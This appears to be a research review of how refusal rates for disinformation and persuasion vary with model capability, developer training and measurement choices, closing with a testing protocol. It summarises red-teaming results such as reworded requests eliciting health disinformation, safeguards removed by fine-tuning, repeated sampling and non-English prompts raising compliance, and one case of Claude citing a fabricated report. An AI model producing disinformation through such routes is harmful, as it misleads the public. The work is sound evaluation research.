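Training can change how often a model refuses while barely affecting its other abilities. Among finished models, whether the more capable ones refuse more depends on what "capable" means. General ability predicts refusal rates poorly. The models that write the most human-seeming text include both frequent and infrequent refusers. Anthropic's models are among the most reluctant to write propaganda and also among the most persuasive.

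### Parameter count and general ability

Parameter count is easy to compare across models but is a rough measure of capability, because a new small model can outperform an old large one. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sent seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or withheld in particular countries, and half adapted topics censored in China to other countries. GPT-4o sorted the responses.

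| Model | Parameters | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 7 billion | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 38.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama version) | 70 billion | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 37.4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that parameter count has no effect on refusal, and that refusal depends instead on developers' safety methods. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion, since one refused the most and the other almost the least. Across the six models of known size, the rank correlation between size and refusal is about −0.1. But six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, so it would be safer to conclude that size has no visible effect.

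Their follow-up test shows how a weak model can get a high refusal rate while rarely refusing. They asked each model whether it could answer questions about the topics in a prompt, leaving out the prompt's political demand. They report a refusal rate of 26.7% for Llama 3.1 and treat it as evidence of censorship. However, that rate excludes irrelevant or nonsensical responses, which made up 87% of the model's total. Only about 3% of all its responses were refusals.

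The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures ability more directly, using models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It compares these scores with how well the models withstood attacks on their safeguards in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes robustness mostly to the effort developers put into building and testing defences.

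The institute doesn't name the models or developers it tested, so its results can't show whose products are safest, but they do show large differences between systems. One of its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. Some systems had strong protection against biological misuse but much weaker protection against other kinds of misuse. Open models were especially hard to protect, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its refusals. The institute eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

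A more capable model can make a system easier to attack, because it may understand inputs that a weaker monitoring program can't read.

Withstanding an attack is different from refusing a plain request. A model can refuse every direct request for false content and still produce it when the request is reworded, as Google's Gemini chatbot did with health disinformation. The R² of 0.097 therefore doesn't directly measure how capability relates to ordinary refusals, though it is evidence against the idea that greater capability by itself protects models from attack.

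### Safety scores that track ability

Developers often cite safety benchmarks as evidence that a new model is safer than the last. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how many of these scores rise with capability. They combined the results of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of test results that varies most across the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the rankings.

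| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | +0.79 |
| Three tests of attacks on safeguards | Not producing harmful content under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
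| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

On about half of the safety benchmarks in the study, scores closely tracked ability. A developer could improve those scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

TruthfulQA is the benchmark most relevant to disinformation. A high score means a model can usually distinguish a true statement from a popular falsehood. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model will present the falsehood as news when a user asks, so a model with a very high score could still produce disinformation on request.

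On the three tests of attacks, more capable models did slightly worse, if anything. With a sample of 26 models, the smaller of these correlations could be due to chance. Differences between developers may explain some of the rest. For example, one of the most capable models in the sample, Mixtral 8x22B, came from Mistral, whose models have rarely refused in other studies.

The WMDP result is much stronger. More capable models scored higher on its multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The scores don't show what a model would write for a malicious user, but they do show that failures to refuse can matter more as models improve.

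Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate with a model's ability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. They also warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks are independent of ability were often wrong.

### Text that people take for human writing

The election study by Williams and colleagues measured refusals and text quality for the same 13 models. Its newest model dates from April 2024, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the malicious requests about either voting rules or members of parliament.

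The researchers then had 2,340 people judge whether news items, account biographies, posts and replies were written by a person or a machine. Each participant saw a mix of texts, half from one model and half by human writers. Participants judged Llama 3's texts to be human 62% of the time and Gemini's 59%, both higher than the average for texts written by people. These were the two best results, but Gemini was one of the three models that refused frequently and Llama 3 was not. Gemma and GPT-4o similarly differed in how often they refused in the later Slovak experiment.

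Newer models generally seemed more human, with a correlation of −0.82 between a model's age and its score. General ability predicted the score less reliably than age did. GPT-4, one of the most capable models tested, scored below an older version of GPT-3.5. Williams and colleagues suggest that instruction-following and safety training may make a model's texts too similar, which readers notice when they see several together. If so, the training that teaches a model to refuse may also make its writing slightly easier to detect.

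Two of the experiments make it possible to separate refusal from writing ability. Both asked for posts about the same invented scandal, an MP accused of misusing campaign funds, but one used a left-wing persona and the other a right-wing one. The table gives the odds that people took each model's text for human writing, relative to GPT-2, an old, weak model whose odds are set at 1.

| Model | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
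|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3.97 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3.31 | 3.76 |
| Llama 2 | 3.22 | 0.62 |
| Gemma | 3.14 | 1.52 |
| Mistral | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4 | 2.51 | 1.91 |

Llama 2 was among the most convincing writers in the left-wing experiment but did worse than GPT-2 in the right-wing one. Its score fell because it refused some of the right-wing requests; the two tasks were too similar for a difference in writing ability to explain the drop. Llama 2 refused none of the requests for news items, which named no persona, and people took those items for human writing 61% of the time, the highest rate of any model on that task.

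Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini also refused more requests about female MPs than male ones, and more about Labour MPs than Conservative ones. Neither the MP's sex nor party makes an article harder to write, so a lack of ability can't explain these differences. They probably aren't deliberate policy either, because developers have little reason to protect Labour politicians more than Conservative ones. The models may have learned that some subjects are more sensitive than others.

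### Changing people's minds

Researchers also measure persuasion directly, because a text can pass for human writing without convincing anyone. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and others had 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 models trying to persuade them. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, reports that larger models were more persuasive, even among open models that received identical post-training. This is good evidence that size itself made a difference.

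Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger did, and allowed small open models to rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

By 2026, the best models could out-persuade human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

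The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

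Claude's success is relevant because Claude models have had some of the lowest compliance rates in disinformation tests. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the fundraising experiment because it had consistently been the most persuasive model in their earlier experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models across 19,145 participants and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly half of Kanke's requests for misleading replies, while Grok 4.3 refused almost none.

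The results rule out a lack of persuasive skill as the explanation for Claude's refusals. But they don't show that persuasive models generally refuse more. The studies used different tasks and model versions, and Grok-2 was the best of eight models at tailoring false articles to their readers.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. Several leading models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted the AI more after it had promoted the theory. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

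Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones. The instruction probably worked because few accurate claims support a false theory, which left the model with little evidence to present. Safeguards other than refusal can therefore reduce the effect of a capable model.

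### Why experiments may overstate the effect

These persuasion experiments measure what a model can do when someone agrees to a conversation and pays attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

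Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert effect may be small because hidden arguments are weak or because the policy rarely came up. Either way, a chatbot that users open for other reasons has few chances to persuade them, however skilled it is.

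The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence that AI persuades people outside studies nearly as strongly as the experiments suggest. Successful covert campaigns would be hard to observe, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they aren't happening.

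A model's persuasiveness score is a poor estimate of the harm it would do if it stopped refusing. But none of this research is evidence that false articles are harmless, because most of the experiments tested dialogue, and a news article reaches people who never agreed to a conversation.

### Whether models will try to persuade

The test by Kowal and colleagues measures only whether a model is willing to persuade, not whether it succeeds. The test instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and another model judges whether it tries. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and support for terrorism or torture. Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, so all of them were able to do the basic task.

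Refusal on the most harmful statements didn't follow model size. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, nearly always refused. GPT-4o-mini, also small, usually attempted the task, and did so more often than the larger GPT-4o. Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern, with Claude Opus 4 attempting it in around 30% of cases and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 almost always refusing.

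GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 harmful cases. When Kowal and colleagues asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused all 100 times. The model evidently recognised that the acts were harmful, but its safeguards covered helping with them much better than encouraging someone else to do them. (The choice of judge matters little here. Five judge models put the rate of attempts between 56% and 65%.)

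The researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4o to drop its safeguards. Refusal rates, which varied by type of harm, fell from 9–39% to 0–2%, and the copy tried to persuade in at least 93% of cases for every type. The original model already had this ability, but its refusals had concealed it.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the original test, later repeated it on newer models. The figures below for the newer models and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The figures for the other older models come from the original test.

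| Developer | Older model | Harmful attempts | Newer model | Harmful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59% | GPT-5.1 | Below 10% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly all |

All three companies' models became more capable, but two companies' models became much less willing and the third's became much more willing. Of the 12 models in the original test, only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both small and old, had been more willing than Gemini 3 Pro.

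The timing also suggests that developers can change this behaviour when they try. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about its first results, and its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts. The companies may already have been working on the problem, so the disclosure wasn't necessarily the cause. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved within a single model generation, and Gemini 3 Pro then lost the improvement.

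### Accuracy, danger and policy

Greater capability may make refusals more accurate, and larger models do tend to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The election study partly supports this. Llama 3 and Gemini answered all the ordinary election questions, while Llama 2 and Gemma, which were older or smaller, refused some. Gemini still refused many of the malicious requests, so it wasn't simply more permissive.

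But greater accuracy doesn't imply more refusals overall, since refusal also depends on training. No GPT-3 model of any size refused to write false articles, and Gemini 3 Pro was surely able to recognise that support for terrorism is harmful.

A second explanation is that compliance is more dangerous when the model is more capable. The WMDP scores and the persuasion experiments support this, since more capable models have more hazardous knowledge and argue better. The case is weaker for disinformation than for weapons, because small models trained to persuade can be as persuasive as large ones, cheap models already write passable false news, and the effects on opinion outside experiments look small so far.

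A more dangerous model may also refuse more if its developer responds to the danger with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did for a model that was better at hacking.

The third account, that the developer's policy sets the refusal rate whatever the model's ability, explains the rates best. It fits the large differences between models of similar size, the uneven protection that the UK AI Security Institute found, and the opposite changes at Google and its two rivals. Changes to a single model are the most persuasive evidence, because its general ability stays nearly the same.

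However, "policy" is a slightly misleading word here. Google probably did not decide that Gemini 3 Pro should argue for terrorism. It may have neglected this kind of request, or accidentally weakened an earlier safeguard while training the model for something else. The account works better if it covers everything a developer does to a model, including mistakes. Even then, it does not explain some refusals by weak models, which may decline because they know too little about a subject or language.

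A refusal on its own is poor evidence that a model can't do the task. Testers can learn more from the same model's performance on a similar but legitimate task, as with Claude's fundraising, or from a copy of the model without safeguards. They can also score only the responses in which the model complied, but that can mislead if the model refuses the hardest requests. This problem doesn't arise with Llama 2's news items, because the model refused none of those requests.

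## How to compare refusal rates fairly

Two published refusal rates can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for soundly comparing attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeed in getting forbidden content from a model. Its argument applies to refusal rates too, because both are shares of a set of responses that a judge has labelled.

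They treat the rate from a test as an estimate of something more general, such as the chance that a model would refuse a request drawn at random from all those the tester cares about. A fair comparison then needs "conceptual coherence", meaning that the two underlying quantities are comparable, and "measurement validity", meaning that each test measures its quantity accurately. They illustrate a failure of coherence with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better, and adding more patients wouldn't help.

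### The mix of requests

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If half the requests in a test are harmful, its overall refusal rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%.

If a tenth are harmful, the same model scores

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%.

The mix of harmful and harmless requests can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a more cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. On the test with one-tenth harmful requests, it refuses 20.3% overall, so it looks much less cautious than a model that refused 47.5% on the other test.

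Al Hasan and Biswas correct for the mix when they compare refusals of prompts about different social groups, because some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. Their formula is

P(refusal | adj(C)) = Σ P(refusal | C, t) × P(t),

where C is the group, t is the kind of prompt (harmless or toxic), and the sum runs over both kinds. P(t) is the share of each kind in the whole benchmark, not in the prompts about that group. They subtract this adjusted rate from the observed one to see how much of the observed rate comes from the mix. The gaps reached 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, which is small next to the differences between models but could matter in a comparison of groups.

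The same formula can compare models. With a common mix of 30% harmful requests, the two imaginary models refuse 30.5% and 36.9% of requests, which is the right order. But the correction needs separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, so nobody can apply it to a study that published only an overall rate. It also can't correct for one test having harder requests than the other.

Comparisons of refusal rates also depend on how much weight each form of request gets. Kanke used 15 request templates in seven forms and found that GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3%. Four of the forms had three templates each and the others had one, so each of those four counted three times as much as each of the others. If every form has equal weight, GPT-5.5's rate falls to 46.7%, slightly below Claude's 47.1%. The right weighting depends on whose requests the test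 should represent.

Testing models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones can change how far apart they appear. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 9% of requests to promote state-linked claims and GPT-5.6 Sol with 44%, a gap of 35 points. The researchers also subtracted each model's compliance rate on those requests from its rate on harmless political facts. On this measure, Haiku scored 61 and Sol 51, a gap of 10 points. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 63, slightly more than any Claude model, although it complied with 34% of the harmful requests. The measure is equivalent to Youden's J, so it also shifts with a model's threshold for refusing.

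### Requests labelled harmful that are not

A model can get a high rate of harmful compliance because some of the requests labeled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 prompts from an earlier study, each meant to break an AI company's usage policy, and found that some were innocent. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Different models had complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts at the first attempt, and with over 80% in some categories.

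Ten of the prompts concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly allowed. A model that refused only the clear violation would score 90% for harmful compliance, even though every answer it gave would be defensible.

Tests of disinformation also differ in what they count as harmful. Modi and colleagues used six health claims that contradict the scientific consensus. Quelle and colleagues left out claims that an automated fact-check rated true, but kept those it could not verify. They count a post as a failure if it would help a state's campaign, even if its claim is not strictly false. Copilot failed on 47% of direct requests in the health test and GPT-5.6 Sol on 44.5% in Quelle and colleagues' test, but these similar rates measure different things.

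### One try or many

If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in ten independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A study that counts a request as a failure when any of ten responses is harmful will report a much higher failure rate than one that collects a single response, even if both test the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method succeeded if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the other had only one response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

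They also collected 50 responses from Llama-2-7B to each of the 160 prompts described above. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. With one response per prompt, the original study had reported 31%. The two studies used different judges, but repeated sampling probably explains most of the increase.

The 65% figure assumes that the model has the same 10% chance of complying with every request. A model could also average 10% by always complying with one request in ten and never with the rest, and then ten tries would still give 10%. Real models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so repeating a request reveals little. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings for Llama 2, the single-try rate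 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A difference in temperature may therefore have little effect on a comparison of single-try rates but invalidate a comparison of rates over many tries.

Zugecova and colleagues collected three responses per request at a temperature of 1 and counted each one separately. Using a phrase search, they found that Gemma-2-27B refused 65% of the time. If the tries were independent, Gemma would refuse all three only 27% of the time, so a user who asked three times would get at least one answer that wasn't a refusal 73% of the time, compared with 35% for a single request. The 73% figure is closer to what a persistent propagandist would experience. Both figures are useful, but researchers should say which one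 they are reporting.

### Small samples and shared topics

ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation in response to the 30 direct requests from Modi and colleagues. To find how high the true failure rate could be, set the chance of seeing no failures in 30 tries at 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%.

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a good estimate of this upper limit. Both products also had no failures across all 90 requests, which lowers the limit to about 3.3%.

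These limits assume that the requests are independent, but the 90 requests cover only six false claims, with 15 requests for each. A model that recognises the vaccine hoax in one request will probably recognise it in the other 14. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

n ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ],

where *n* is the number of requests, *m* is the number per topic, and ρ measures how alike the responses within a topic are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 90 requests are worth about 24 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 12%. If ρ is 1, they are worth six, and the limit is 39%. Even that limit treats the six claims as a random sample, when most of them are famous hoaxes that models find easy to reject.

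Chance can also produce an apparent change over time. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, ChatGPT's safety filters acted on 25 of 120 texts in March 2023 and on 15 of 120 a few months later. That is a fall of 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of 1. The real interval is probably wider, because the texts covered only 20 stories. OpenAI may well have changed the model, but these counts are weak evidence that it did.

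Two of the recent studies account for shared topics when calculating their intervals. Kanke drew 1,000 random samples from the 80 claims, keeping all the responses to a claim together, and recalculated the rates for each sample. Quelle and colleagues used a formula that allows for related responses. By contrast, the margins that Al Hasan and Biswas report for OR-Bench match those for independent prompts, even though many of the prompts are related because the benchmark's creators rewrote each harmful request as up to five harmless ones. Airavata's over-refusal rate of 40.7% was published with a margin of 0.34 points, but the margin could be as large as about 0.8. This doesn't change any conclusion about Airavata, but the same mistake would matter in a study with a few hundred prompts.

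Refusal rates are also harder to compare when a benchmark changes every week. Models that Quelle and colleagues added recently had about one week of data, or 50 claims with four responses each. If Claude Opus 5 is one of them, its compliance rate of 13.2% has a margin of error between 5 and 9 points, depending on how alike the four responses to each claim were. The difference between Opus 5 and Haiku (9.0%) could easily be due to chance. The rise from about 3% for Opus 4.8 is more likely to be real, though the two models may have been tested on different claims.

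### Who labels the responses

Vykopal and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 label the same texts, 120 from each model:

| Model | Refusals, people | Refusals, GPT-4 | Disclaimers, people | Disclaimers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 35 | 17 | 11 | 52 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 2 | 12 | 23 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 counted half as many refusals from Falcon as people did, and almost five times as many disclaimers. It also counted 18 refusals and disclaimers from OPT-IML-Max, where people found none. OPT-IML-Max had the weakest writing in the study and often continued the text of the request instead of following it, so GPT-4 may have misclassified some of that model's failures as refusals or disclaimers.

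Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 between two people and 0.45 for GPT-4.

It is better to compare refusal counts from the same judge. GPT-4 counted 42 refusals for Llama 2 and 17 for Falcon, so by its labels Llama 2 refused more than twice as often. People counted 35 refusals for Falcon, but only GPT-4 labelled the texts from Llama 2. Comparing the human count for Falcon with GPT-4's count for Llama 2 would suggest that the two models refused about equally often. Even using the same judge can give a misleading comparison, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models.

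Chouldechova and colleagues show how large this effect can be. If α is the true share of harmful responses, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. In their example, half of each system's responses are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems, yet it reports a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This would happen if the TPR and FPR were 90% and 30% for the first system, and 76% and 16% for the second. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to ensure a fair comparison. They also cite a real case in which two automated judges often labelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with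 other models.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Khan and colleagues used a judge with about 90% accuracy to measure how often Llama-3.3-70B wrote false articles about different countries. If the judge made errors equally often in both directions, correcting for them would raise the reported rate from 65.6% to 69.5% for the United States and from 83.3% to 91.6% for Eswatini, widening the gap from 18 points to 22. Errors that affect all groups equally make differences look smaller, but errors that are more common for one model or country can create a difference that doesn't exist.

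Model judges agree much more about over-refusal than about harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had a Llama model and a Qwen model label the same responses. The correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal, with a κ of 0.847, but 0.356 for harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate, for example, was 0.11% under the Llama judge and 1.12% under the Qwen judge. Most disagreements involved responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer. A small difference between two models is therefore more trustworthy for over-refusal than for harmful compliance.

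One of the researchers also read 50 XSTest responses that the judges had disagreed on, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These add up to more than 50, which would be impossible if agreement meant giving exactly the same label, so it may have meant only agreeing on whether the response was safe. Either way, the check doesn't show which judge to trust on harmful compliance.

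Kanke found a similar pattern with two other judges. Their κ was 0.97 for refusals but 0.45 for "soft refusals", in which a model complies but adds disclaimers that undercut the result. The judges gave the same answer on soft refusals 94.7% of the time, but soft refusals made up only about 5% of responses, so agreement would be high even by chance. Kanke also points out that agreement between judges doesn't make them right, and that no people checked the labels.

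A refusal rate depends on how refusal is defined, even if the judge applies the definition perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a misleading tactic in 51.6% of Kanke's tests, but in only 0.3% was the tactic neither named nor undercut. The first number is relevant to whether Claude will write such text at all, and the second to whether it will write text that someone could post unedited.

Quelle and colleagues compared their judge model's labels with human labels and found 92.3% agreement on whether a model had complied. The judge came from Mistral, and Mistral's models received the worst scores, so bias towards its own family can't explain the ranking.

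### Broken text that counts as safe

Counting malformed texts as safe makes weak models, such as the small Llama models in Macko's data, look safer than they are, but excluding them can overstate how much usable disinformation a model produces. In the study by Leite and colleagues, Vicuna's rate of clean articles was 93.7% with malformed texts excluded and about 66% with them included. The first figure is a better measure of Vicuna's willingness, while the second is closer to its usable output. Researchers should publish separate counts of refusals, clean articles and malformed texts so that readers can calculate either rate.

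Identifying broken text is difficult too. Zugecova and colleagues looked for noise, such as bits of code or unfilled placeholders, with a pattern search and with Gemma as a judge. The search flagged 47% of Falcon's texts and 42% of Mistral-Nemo's, while Gemma flagged 13% and 10%. Agreement between the two methods (κ) was 0.24, compared with 0.89 for refusals. The researchers attribute much of the difference between the methods to false alarms in the pattern search.

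Some researchers exclude refusals from later calculations. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* leaves claims that a model refused to write about out of its main results on how false beliefs spread. This hardly affects the results for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused 13 of 540. If a model refused half its requests, the results would show only what happens after it agrees, and its refusals would have determined which claims were included.

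### Products, versions and settings

A refusal rate describes a particular system on a particular date. Copilot and ChatGPT gave very different results with closely related OpenAI models, so a result for a product isn't a result for the model inside it. Even a test through an API can include the provider's filters. When Quelle and colleagues calculated Kimi K3's 24% compliance rate, they counted Moonshot's blocks on requests about China as refusals. Leaving the blocks out would raise the rate to about 33%. The 24% figure describes the service a programmer would get from Moonshot, while the 33% figure is closer to the behaviour of the model.

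Web search can reduce non-answers by giving a model access to recent news. A tester who counted the non-answers in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* as refusals could mistake that access for a loss of caution. Search can also worsen a product's results. In one NewsGuard test, Claude presented a fabricated report attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* as real and cited a site in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. This differed from its results in NewsGuard's earlier audits.

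System prompts create easily overlooked differences in refusal rates, because companies write their own for their products while researchers often use none. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts about resolving ambiguity raised the share of responses that asked for clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%. A judge that counted those questions as refusals could report this as a large increase in refusals. Prompts that put refusal first raised actual refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

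Language can matter more than any of these. Khan and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B wrote false articles about Nigeria for 69% of requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. Macko found the most filter messages and disclaimers in English texts, with German close behind. Testing only in English will therefore often make a model look more careful than it is in other languages.

A high refusal rate on harmless prompts may reflect poor ability more than caution. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports that a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Al Hasan and Biswas found that a Mistral model of the same size refused 0.04% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts in English. The prompts and judges differed, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The model may have handled Punjabi so badly that it declined requests it didn't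 understand.

### Why Claude scores 52% in one study and zero in another

Leite and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote clean false articles about half the time, while Modi and colleagues got no disinformation from Claude at all. The two studies differed in almost every respect:

| | Leite and colleagues | Modi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
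| Access | Almost certainly the API | The claude.ai website |
| False claims | 324, from fact-checkers | 6 health claims |
| Languages | 4 | English |
| Responses | About 200,000 | 90 |
| Judge | Written rules and Gemma-2-9B | Two people |
| Clean false content | 52.4% when the request named no audience | 0% |

Chance can't explain the difference. If the true failure rate on the health requests were 52%, even six independent responses would all be safe only about 1% of the time. The treatment of disclaimers can't explain it either, because neither team counted a false text with a clear disclaimer as a failure. Language probably contributed little, since the share of clean articles in English was only about five percentage points below the highest share in any language. The judges' errors would have to be enormous to account for the rest. Two-thirds of the health requests were indirect, and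 indirect requests worked very well on several other chatbots, so the form of the health requests did not make them an easier test.

The remaining differences are the claims, the model version and the product. The newer model may be more careful, and the website may have safeguards that the API lacked. But the 2023 team gave the same health requests to Claude 2, a much older model, through a different company's app, and it also refused them all. A model could therefore refuse every request about these six claims without recent training or the claude.ai website, which suggests that the choice of claims explains a large part of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still have been more permissive than both Claude 2 and the newer model.

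Refusal rates also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved very differently in the rumour simulation and in the test by Quelle and colleagues, so no single percentage can represent how readily Claude writes disinformation.

A fairly small experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would send both sets of claims to both versions of Claude, through the API and through the website, and use the same judge for all the responses. Anthropic would have to help, since the public can no longer choose an old model on the website.

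### A short protocol

1. **Fix what is under test.** Decide whether the question concerns a bare model or a product, and keep to that choice for every system in the comparison. Record the exact version, the date, the system prompt, the temperature, the length limit, the language and whether web search was on. Label blocks by an outside filter separately from the model's own refusals where possible.

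2. **Pair harmful requests with harmless ones.** Use the same topics and forms for both, and have people check that the harmful requests really break the stated rule and that the harmless ones don't. Publish a refusal rate for each kind. If an overall rate is necessary, give every model the same mix.

3. **Score quality apart from willingness.** Record whether the model refused, added a disclaimer, argued against the claim, wrote a balanced text, complied or failed to write anything coherent. Then score the quality of the texts in which it complied, and say how many there were.

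4. **Use several judges and check them against people.** Choose judges from different developers, and hide from them which model wrote each response. Have at least two people label a random sample from every model, including responses on which the judges agreed, and publish the judges' error rates for each model separately.

5. **Repeat the runs.** Collect several responses to each request and report the single-try rate. If persistent users matter, also report how often at least one response complied, with the same number of tries for every model. Repeat the whole test on another date if the system is a product that its developer can update without notice.

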